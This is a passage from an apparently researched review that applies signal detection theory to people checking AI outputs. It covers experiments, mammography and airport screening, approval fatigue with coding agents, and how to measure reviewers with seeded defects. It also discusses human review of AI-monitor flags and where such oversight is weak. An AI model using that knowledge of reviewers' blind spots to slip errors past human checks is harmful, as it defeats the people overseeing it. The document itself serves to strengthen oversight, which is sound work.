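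People also respond differently to the same error when they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a human colleague had given the mark and told others that an AI had. The work deserved 8 for half of the teachers and 2 for the rest, so the mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

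When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if the original was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. The regression estimate of this difference was larger, at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

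d′ and c cannot be estimated separately from this result, because every mark was wrong, so false alarms were impossible, and the outcome was a distance in points rather than a decision to flag or accept. A loss of sensitivity is unlikely, however, because the teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct and could work out the fair mark by counting. The label could not have made that information harder to see, but it may have made some teachers less inclined to count, or less willing to overrule the mark after counting.

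The label mattered only for harsh marks, which a general tendency to trust AI would not explain. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

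### Recommendations and displays

Benk and Miller provide the most direct evidence that an interface can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Their simulated AI was right 70% of the time. The criterion was 0.19 lower among people who received the AI's recommendation than among people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower among those who also received an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. Showing evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

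This criterion was for saying that a theme was present, not for rejecting the AI's advice, so lowering it makes people more likely to agree when the AI wrongly proposes a theme. An explanation meant to help people judge the recommendation may therefore have made them easier to persuade.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) applied signal detection theory to a task closer to ordinary review, in which people confirmed or rejected information an AI had extracted. In two online experiments, the information people received beforehand and how the material was displayed significantly affected how well they detected errors.

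### Warnings about AI errors

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and experiments on such warnings have had conflicting results. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified pictures of fictional tissue samples as diseased or healthy, based on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

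A hit here means rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which also uses the equal-variance model, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. This reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. The paper also restricts both rates to cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, since people who already agree with the advice have nothing to decide.

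In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the AI was right about the samples with 60% dark cells, which were about as hard as the misleading ones. Those samples therefore provide a reasonable false-alarm rate for calculating d′ and c.

| What participants learned about the AI | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 87% | 7% | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 80% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.36 |
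| Nothing about its accuracy | 71% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.55 |

The uninformed group seems to have had both a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, but lapses, in which people accept advice without looking at the sample, would produce the same pattern. If people in the best group had only become stricter, until their hit rate fell to 71%, their false-alarm rate would have dropped to about 2%. If they had instead accepted another 18% of the advice without looking at the sample, the false-alarm rate would have dropped to about 6%, which is closer to the uninformed group's 5%.

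Individual differences also fit this explanation. The uninformed group wrongly followed the AI on an average of 29% of the misleading samples. The standard deviation was 37 percentage points, so a minority who followed it almost every time probably account for much of that average. The warning may have worked mainly by getting these people to look at the samples.

The evidence that the wording matters is weak, although the paper's title emphasises the risk of error. The group told about wrong recommendations did not differ significantly from the group told about correct ones. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

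In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced the influence of wrong advice. But in the third, people who had both a warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found that participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of AI advice critically performed worse than those given neutral instructions. The participants, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online, classified either geometric figures or real and fake pictures, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that became less accurate partway through.

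The difference may lie in how easily people could check the advice. Vicente and Matute's participants knew the rule and could see which colour was more common. Peters and Scharlau's participants had to classify the geometric figures without being told the rules, and they could not be sure whether a picture was fake. If people cannot tell good advice from bad, scepticism leads them to reject good advice as well.

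Suppose one in five recommendations is wrong and a warning lowers a person's criterion for rejecting advice from 1 to 0.5. For someone with a d′ of 3, the share of correct decisions rises from 93% to 95%. For someone with a d′ of 1, it falls from 81% to 77%. The same warning can therefore make decisions more accurate among people who can check the outputs and less accurate among people who can't.

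### Rarer errors and longer sessions

Few of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong. Matzen and colleagues did so most thoroughly, using an AI that was right about 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the time. People's overall accuracy rose as the AI improved, because they nearly always agreed with it when it was right. But they became worse at noticing its false alarms, even though they only had to look at the letter in the box to check them. Their accuracy on false alarms was significantly lower with the 95% AI than with the 50% one.

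This resembles the low-prevalence effect, but the evidence is limited. Each participant who worked with the most accurate AI saw only two false alarms. In the next experiment, with 587 participants and an AI that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, people noticed somewhat fewer errors when the AI was more accurate, but the trend was not significant. That experiment did not test the 95% level, where the earlier decline had appeared.

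People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy may matter in addition to its true error rate. Among those whose AI was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy dealt correctly with 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for people who estimated it correctly. Both groups were right 98.8% of the time when the AI was right. Overconfidence in the AI may have made people search less, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who miss an AI's errors will think it is more accurate.

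People can estimate an AI's error rate fairly accurately and still follow its wrong advice. Vicente and Matute's uninformed participants estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they were the most likely to follow its wrong advice.

Beck and colleagues tested whether early experience of an AI affects later checking. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. Three figures may be too few to change expectations, particularly as nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so anyone who missed the early errors would have had no reason to become suspicious.

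There is even less evidence about time on task. Vicente and Matute's uninformed group followed wrong advice more often in the second half of the AI-assisted samples than in the first. The groups that knew the AI's accuracy showed no such increase. When the researchers then switched the AI off, the uninformed group's errors on the same kind of sample fell sharply. Tiredness would have persisted without the AI, so these participants had probably come to rely on its advice.

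In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion between the first ten decisions and the next ten, but people with no AI did not. Feedback also stopped after the first ten, so the change may have been a response to losing feedback as well as to longer exposure to the AI. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people's trust in their AI rose and their distrust fell after its advice deteriorated, although the researchers had expected trust to fall.

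All of these sessions were short. Half of Benk and Miller's participants finished their 20 decisions within 35 minutes. The emissions experiment involved only ten figures, and its software did not record the order in which people saw the last seven, so Beck and colleagues could not look for a decline. People spent 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 seconds on each of the rest, which could reflect either flagging attention or practice. In the coding experiment, people caught more defects in the second half of the session.

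None of these experiments had people check hundreds of outputs of which only one in a hundred was defective, the situation that worries organisations most. Experiments with other tasks are still the main basis for believing that reviewers of AI outputs miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare or after hours of checking.

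## Field studies of professional reviewers

Most of the evidence about professional reviewers at work comes from breast-cancer screening. A reader examines a woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breasts) and either clears her or recalls her for further tests. A recall is equivalent to flagging an output, so recalling a woman with cancer is a hit and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. Like many people who check AI outputs, these readers rarely see a defect, set their own pace, and may not learn for years what they missed.

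### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. They added the cases over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case was read by one radiologist. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a test that lasted about three hours. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the error rates under the equal-variance model.

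| | Clinic (1% prevalence) | Test (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six test readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so someone in the right frame of mind could see the cancers.

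The criterion was stricter in the clinic, as the laboratory experiments predict, but d′ was also lower. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also take these data to suggest that low prevalence lowers d′. The support for this is weak, because the clinic rates come from only 50 readings with cancer and 50 without, and the gap of 0.4 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.3. However, if the evidence that readers perceive is twice as spread out for cancers as for healthy breasts, the gap in sensitivity grows to about 0.7, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

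The comparison also confounds prevalence with the other differences between a clinic and a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there, where the patients seemed real. That is fair, but a recall in the test didn't worry a patient or require a follow-up appointment, so radiologists might have recalled more readily even if cancer had been as rare as in the clinic. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a realistic test at 1% would require them to read thousands of normal cases.

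The researchers chose cases of varied difficulty, including some mammograms that earlier readers had passed, so the 30% miss rate does not estimate how many cancers radiologists miss in general.

Evans and colleagues summarise earlier work by Gur and colleagues that seemed to conflict with the low-prevalence effect. A laboratory study in 2003 found that prevalence did not change the area under radiologists' ROC curves, but a reanalysis in 2008 found that their confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. These findings are compatible because a change of criterion leaves the area unchanged, and they match the later meta-analysis of laboratory experiments.

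It isn't clear whether radiologists adapt to the prevalence of cancer or of suspicious findings. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer might be present in 0.5% of screening images, but findings suspicious enough to need more tests might be present in 5–10% of cases. Radiologists flag suspicious findings, so targets may seem to them much more common than cancer is. Similarly, an engineer who flags anything odd will flag something far more often than real bugs occur.

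### Airport screeners

Chen and Howe describe two experiments with other professionals, one with airport baggage screeners and one with cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears. In both, d′ was lower when targets were rare. A burst of work with frequent targets loosened the criterion, both during the burst and in the rare-target work that followed, and also raised d′. Three sets of results from professionals therefore point to some loss of sensitivity, although the meta-analysis found no sign that professionals and novices differed.

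The benefit of a burst wears off after a few dozen items, so bursts would be awkward to use in a full day's work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* still reports some evidence that they help at airports. It also notes that experts in airports and clinics get partial feedback at best.

Evidence from real checkpoints is harder to interpret. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites an undercover operation in which screeners missed more than 70% of mock guns, knives and explosives. In experiments by Sterchi and colleagues, certified screeners caught 79% of familiar prohibited items under normal instructions. The rarity of prohibited items at real checkpoints may explain part of this difference, but undercover testers may also hide weapons better than experimenters do. The 70% figure also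 comes without a false-alarm rate, so the screeners' d′ and c are unknown.

The fake threats that airports insert into X-rays of real bags also let them measure a hit rate for the fakes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe one study that used such images with 22 screeners at an international airport. Some screeners worked for their usual 20 minutes, while others could work for up to an hour and stop when they wished. The two groups detected about the same share of the fake threats. Detection showed little sign of declining over time when bags came slowly or at a moderate rate, but it did decline when the workload was high.

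With 22 screeners, the study could easily fail to detect a modest difference. Its results also cover only fake threats, and they apply to real weapons to the extent that the two look alike, which CREST doubted.

### Time on task in breast screening

In England, two readers independently judge each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. If both go through a batch in the same order and become less vigilant along the way, they are least vigilant for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a remedy in which one reader goes through the batch backwards. Their trial covered 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres, and a computer randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

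| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a detected cancer | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so the remedy almost certainly did less than they had hoped.

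The remedy could have failed even if detection did decline during a batch, but the researchers also looked at how individual readers changed as they worked through one. Readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first, but the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. The researchers had expected neither pattern, having planned the trial around a decline in detections.

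A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to appear. The 2024 study therefore used the trial's records to follow readers through several batches in a row, up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. This took most readers over two hours. The study also counted cancers found in the three years after screening, including many that both readers had missed.

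| Women read since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.7% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.7% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.2% | 55 seconds |

Cancer detection did not change significantly. Recalls fell the same way whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so the fall was not due to differences between the women.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with time on task. Overall accuracy did improve, but it depends almost entirely on the results for healthy women, who are about 99% of those screened, so the improvement does not mean that readers became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The researchers suggest instead that d′ stays the same while readers demand more evidence and stop searching sooner as a session goes on. These changes correspond to the two thresholds that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed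 for rare targets.

A stricter criterion should reduce hits slightly, and the results are consistent with that. The odds of detecting a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2% for every five women read, which compounds to about 8% over 200 women, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In the first session of the day, false alarms fell from 4.7% to 3.5%, which corresponds to a rise of 0.14 standard deviations in the criterion. If the hit rate began at 80%, that rise alone would lower it to about 76%, well within the interval.

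The study recommends letting readers read up to 200 women's cases without interruption if they wish. Whether this is wise depends on how one weighs fewer recalls against possibly missed cancers. Near the end of such a session, a reader recalls about 14 fewer women per 1,000 than at the start. If the 8% estimate were right, the reader would also find about 0.6 fewer cancers per 1,000, though the second reader might catch some of them.

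#### A stricter criterion in Norway

Norwegian records show the fall in hits more clearly. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table gives their adjusted estimates at four positions in a batch and the d′ and c these imply.

| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
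| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

A stricter criterion explains this pattern almost perfectly under the equal-variance model. If the evidence is twice as spread out for cancers as for non-cancers, sensitivity (d_a) falls from about 2.6 to 2.3, so a small loss remains possible.

The Norwegian radiologists found about 10% fewer cancers per 1,000 readings at position 200 than at position 10, which is close to the English estimate of 8%. The main difference is that only the Norwegian decline was statistically significant, so only that study reports a decline in detections.

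The Norwegian radiologists also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds per woman at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in hits. They suggest that reading many normal mammograms in a row may also lower a radiologist's expectation of finding cancer, in which case part of the time-on-task effect is a prevalence effect.

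#### Why screening differs from the laboratory

Mackworth's observers lost a large share of their detections within half an hour, while mammogram readers lost at most a few percentage points in two hours. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers decline less because they set their own pace, choose when to take breaks and care about finding cancer. These reasons are plausible, but the study did not vary any of them, so it can't show which ones matter.

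Professional skill alone probably does not prevent decline over time, because radiologists' performance falls in some laboratory tests. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six radiology experiments in which abnormal cases were unusually common. Backmann and colleagues report that in this kind of research, hits and false alarms both fell over sequences of 60 to 100 X-rays or chest scans, but not over sequences of 27 to 50 mammograms.

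Rest seems to have made the English readers more willing to flag, with no clear gain in detections, which is not what a theory of exhaustion would predict. They recalled 4.7% of women after a break of at least 20 minutes and 5% after at least eight hours away. In *Take a break* (2023), breaks reduced the fatigue of people reading three-dimensional mammograms but did not affect their accuracy.

Tiredness may still do harm over a whole working day. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts.

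The effect of time of day may also depend on experience. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) reported that less experienced radiologists recalled more women later in the day. According to The Hospitalist, their odds of a false alarm on three-dimensional mammograms rose by about 12% per hour, compared with 1.6% for more experienced colleagues. The change within a session goes in the opposite direction, so an organisation that measured only the change since the last break could miss the change over the day.

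### A field experiment with feedback

The screening studies could observe how readers' criteria changed, but they did not try to change them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tried to do so on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. AI developers use such labels to train their systems. The 290 participants judged whether each white blood cell was a "blast", which here meant a cancerous cell.

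Two thirds of the images came without feedback, like the unlabelled images in the platform's ordinary work, although the researchers knew the right answers. Blasts always made up 20% of these. The remaining third came with feedback and determined who won the prizes. The researchers randomly divided the platform's users into four groups, which differed in two ways:

- Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback.
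- Participants either answered yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

With 20% blasts in the feedback, individual participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. The midpoints of these ranges give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. With 50% blasts in the feedback, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Changing the proportion of blasts in the feedback therefore changed how participants judged images for which they received no feedback.

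Feedback alone may not have been responsible, because balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images a participant saw from 20% to 30%. Participants could have noticed this without paying attention to their scores.

The looser criterion isn't necessarily better, either. With a d′ of 1.5, a prevalence of 20% and both errors equally bad, the best c is about 0.9. The participants with 20% feedback were already less strict than that, and their criterion would be the best one if a miss were about twice as bad as a false alarm. Balanced feedback is worthwhile only if misses are even worse than that, as they may well be in cancer diagnosis.

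#### Combining and recalibrating judgements

Epping and colleagues then combined nine randomly chosen judgements of each image. With 20% feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts. Averaging the probability estimates gave a much lower miss rate, because an estimate of 40% carries more information than a "no".

They also corrected the probabilities for systematic error. If a participant says q, the corrected probability r satisfies

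ln(r/(1 − r)) = a × ln(q/(1 − q)) + b

where a and b are constants that make the answers fit the images with known labels as well as possible. The constant a stretches or compresses the participant's probabilities, and b shifts them all up or down.

Applying this to each individual raised the miss rate for blasts to 58%, but it lowered the false alarm rate to about 3% and raised correct decisions from roughly 83% to 86%. Epping and colleagues describe this as making the prevalence effect more extreme. Good calibration should also produce this shift when blasts are uncommon and both kinds of error count equally.

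Averaging nine of these corrected answers still left about 55% of blasts undetected. The averages were too low, since about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. One likely reason is that a person who can't tell whether an image is a blast sensibly answers near 20%, which lowers the average even when others have good evidence.

A second correction, applied to the averages, solved this problem. Misses dropped to about 9%, with false alarms still at about 3%, which gives a d′ of 3.2. This correction kept the images in the same order of suspicion, so it could only change the criterion. The gain in sensitivity came from pooling nine people. If their errors had been independent, nine people with a d′ of 1.5 could have reached 4.5, so shared errors reduced the gain considerably.

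Simple majority voting can increase misses when targets are rare. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students judged blood cells without feedback and missed 51.1% of blasts when 10% of the cells were blasts. If seven people each independently miss a blast with that probability, a majority of them will miss it 52.4% of the time. Misses also rose with the number of voters in the real data. An organisation that uses several reviewers for rare defects should therefore be wary of requiring a majority before it acts on a flag.

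A prevalence of 20% is still high compared with the prevalence in cancer screening or in a good coding agent's output. The analysis left out anyone who labelled fewer than 200 images, and balanced feedback may have influenced who kept labelling.

### People who use AI at work

Most evidence from people who check AI outputs in their jobs is self-reported. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI at least once a week to write clinical documents. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the outputs line by line before adding them to a patient's record.

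If clinicians read none of the other 30% of drafts, the lapse rate would be 0.3, and a clinician who catches 84% of the defects in the drafts they read would catch only 59% overall. The real loss could be smaller if clinicians skim the remaining drafts or skip mainly routine ones, or larger if they overstate how carefully they check.

Of the 56 users, 36 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. This does not give the prevalence of defects, because nobody counted the drafts and clinicians who check little will find few errors. Users who trusted AI more checked a smaller share of its outputs (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who check less see fewer errors that would damage their trust.

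Many coding agents ask the user to approve certain actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long reliance on AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. In signal detection terms, approval fatigue is a growing lapse rate and the erosion of skills is a loss of sensitivity.

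A high approval rate might seem to be evidence of approval fatigue, but it reveals neither d′ nor c. The share of requests that a user approves is

1 − [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

where p is the share of requests that are defective. This is one equation with three unknowns. The following hypothetical users all approve 95% of requests.

| User | Defective requests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Escaped defects per 1,000 requests |
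|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with an unreliable agent | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Average user with a better agent | 1% | 62% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4 |
| User who rejects requests at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.6 | 48 |

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. If approvals rise from 95% to 99%, the agent may have improved, users may count fewer things as problems, or they may have stopped reading. Users also reject harmless requests because they have changed their minds about what they want, and these rejections look like false alarms in the log.

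### What field records leave out

In ordinary work, defects in passed items are discovered late, and some are never discovered. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer was found at a later screening. They judged that 22% of the cancers had been missed the first time and that another 32% had shown minimal signs. The hit rate therefore depends heavily on whether cancers with minimal signs count as misses. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers know about the later diagnosis.

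Using a second reviewer to establish the truth only partly solves the problem. The Norwegian study counted a cancer only if at least one of two radiologists had flagged it, so it left out any that both missed. If each radiologist actually catches 75% of cancers, and their flags on women with cancer have a correlation of 0.5, together they will miss about 16% of the cancers, and each will seem to catch 89%. That is about the rate Backmann and colleagues estimated for position 10. Code review has the same weakness if an organisation counts only the bugs its reviewers found.

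Field records also lack random assignment. Readers decide how long to work, so those who read 200 cases in a row may differ from those who stop after 40. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore compared sessions of similar length and found that recalls fell in all of them. A company that switches to a better AI model has a harder problem, because it can't use its records to separate the effect of rarer defects from that of subtler ones.

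Epping and colleagues used random assignment and knew the truth about every image, but only because they had chosen the images in advance. Random assignment is the easier of the two for an organisation that reviews AI outputs, which can vary session lengths or feedback among its reviewers. To learn the truth about passed outputs, it must either pay someone to re-examine a sample or plant known defects beforehand.

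## Measuring a reviewer with seeded defects

Planting known defects among ordinary outputs lets an organisation count a reviewer's hits and misses without waiting for failures. If it also counts the reviewer's false alarms, it can estimate both d′ and c.

Few organisations seem to measure reviewers by planting defects in AI outputs. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose doing so at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Outside testers have planted failures to test two of these companies' AI monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the people who review what the monitors flag. By contrast, US clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients. Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks under the EU's AI Act to range from checklists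 to experiments. A checklist can establish that somebody has warned the overseer about trusting AI too much, but not how many defects the overseer catches.

### Preparing the known outputs

The simplest way to make a known defect is to take an output that experts have verified and change one thing, as *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends. The unaltered original can serve as a known sound output for a different reviewer.

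Someone then has to check that the change really is a defect. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments and showed human reviewers the original and altered designs side by side. The reviewers chose the sounder design before learning what the flaw was, then judged the flaw valid, ambiguous or invalid. An organisation could use the same procedure and discard any seeded defect that its experts consider debatable.

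An AI can also produce the defects. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) instructed a language model to give a convincing but false answer to a medical question. This takes little effort, but mistakes made on request may not resemble the ones the AI makes by itself.

Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that seeded errors measure only how well a reviewer detects the kinds of error that were seeded. A reviewer may have a d′ of 3 for leaked passwords and 1 for faulty statistics, and a single figure for both would depend on the proportion of each in the test.

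### Running the test

The organisation places the known outputs at random positions in the reviewer's ordinary queue, with the same number of each kind in every hour. For each one, it records the reviewer, the time and the decision. It should decide beforehand what counts as a flag, and whether flagging a seeded output for an unrelated reason counts as a hit. At the end, it calculates the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each reviewer and each hour, and converts them into d′ and c with the usual formulas.

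The drills that Hunter and colleagues propose score only the seeded mistakes, so they omit false alarms. The measure that Pistillo and colleagues suggest, the share of seeded flaws that both the AI monitors and the people miss, also omits false alarms.

That measure also combines the reviewers' performance with the monitors'. To measure the reviewers alone, the organisation has to put the defects directly into their queue. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week. Defects seeded across all the agents' work would hardly ever reach a person, but adding 50 to the reviewers' queue would double their weekly workload.

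A test with seeded defects must not cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so if a reviewer approves code with a seeded security hole, another safeguard has to stop its release. Hunter and colleagues recommend checking for harm after each drill and keeping drills away from emergencies. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment, even though people may behave differently there.

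### How precise the estimate is

A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 seeded defects might have caught 36 or 44 of another 50. The usual formula for the resulting uncertainty in d′ comes from Gourevitch and Galanter (1967):

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H)/(n_d × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n_s × φ(z(F))²) ]

Here n_d is the number of seeded defects, n_s is the number of known sound outputs, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve (Excel's NORM.S.DIST with FALSE as the second argument). H(1 − H)/n_d is the sampling variance of the hit rate H. Dividing by φ² converts it to the z scale, where a small change in a rate produces a larger change in z when the rate is close to 0 or 1.

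Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of 50 seeded defects and flags 10% of 200 known sound outputs. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12. The two parts of the formula are

- defects: 0.16/(50 × 0.280²) = 0.041
- sound outputs: 0.09/(200 × 0.175²) = 0.015

The total is about 0.055, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.24 for d′. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 1.7 to 2.6. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that range means hit rates from 51% to 83%, so even this fairly large test leaves a lot of doubt about how good the reviewer is. The standard error of c is half that of d′, so the interval around the estimated c of 0.22 is about 0 to 0.45.

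Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the defects, but for a reviewer who seldom flags anything, most of it comes from the sound outputs. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the sound outputs' contribution to the variance would rise from 0.015 to 0.070, and the standard error would rise to 0.33. In an example from Gan and Gan, with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 defective and 100 sound cases give a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 sound cases instead reduces it to 0.16.

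The formula is less reliable in small tests. In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) found that the standard interval is quite accurate for a d′ of up to 2.5 with more than 50 to 100 outputs of each kind. For smaller tests, he calculated the probability of every possible number of hits and false alarms. In *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, Suero, Privado and Botella (2017) compared the methods by simulation and recommended Miller's because the usual formula can severely overestimate the variance.

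### Detecting a decline during a session

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests tracking over time the share of seeded faults a reviewer catches, as an indicator of vigilance. Telling whether a decline comes from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion requires comparing d′ and c between hours, which takes far more seeded defects than measuring a reviewer once.

The variance of the difference between two hourly estimates is the sum of their variances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation needs the standard error of the difference to be no more than the fall divided by 2.8, or about 0.18 for a fall of 0.5. The table assumes that the reviewer's hit rate starts at 80%, that the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, and that each hour contains four known sound outputs for every seeded defect.

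| Fall in d′ | Hit rate in the last hour | Seeded defects needed in each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 160 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 660 |

With only 50 seeded defects in each hour, a real fall of 0.5 would reach significance about a third of the time, so finding no significant decline is weak evidence that there was none.

Nobody can carefully review 160 seeded defects and 640 sound outputs in an hour, so the organisation has to spread them over many sessions. For example, it could place 8 defects and 32 sound outputs in both the first and last hours of 20 sessions. It could also save effort by investigating the reviewer's flags on ordinary outputs and counting the unfounded ones as false alarms. If defects are rare, nearly all ordinary outputs are sound, so this gives a large sample. But even with unlimited sound outputs, detecting a fall of 0.5 would take about 115 seeded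 defects for each of the two hours, totalled across sessions.

Both hours need the same number of known outputs, because the bias in d′ depends on that number. Miller simulated experiments in which two groups had the same sensitivity, but one judged 20 items of each kind and the other judged 80. The group with fewer items appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, rather than the 2.5% expected by chance. Short stretches also produce more hit rates of 1 and false-alarm rates of 0. Hautus found that the log-linear correction for these rates always underestimates d′, whereas replacing only the extreme rates can overestimate or underestimate it.

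### Why the test hit rate is too high

Seeding makes defects more common. If 1,000 ordinary outputs contain 10 defects, adding 50 seeded defects and 200 sound outputs raises prevalence from 1% to 4.8%. A well-calibrated reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 who noticed the increase would lower the criterion c by about 0.76. A reviewer who catches 80% of defects during the test may therefore catch far fewer once the test ends.

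Feedback can add to the problem. In both the probe experiments and the blood-cell labelling experiment, known items with feedback changed how people judged the other items. An organisation that only wants to measure its reviewers should therefore withhold results until the test is over. At airports, Becker and colleagues explain, a screener who spots a projected weapon learns at once that it was a test image, and screeners whose monthly scores are too low must take remedial training. Immediate feedback makes sense if the images are a permanent part of the job, because screeners then apply the same criterion to real weapons as to projected ones, but the score should not be applied to work without seeded items.

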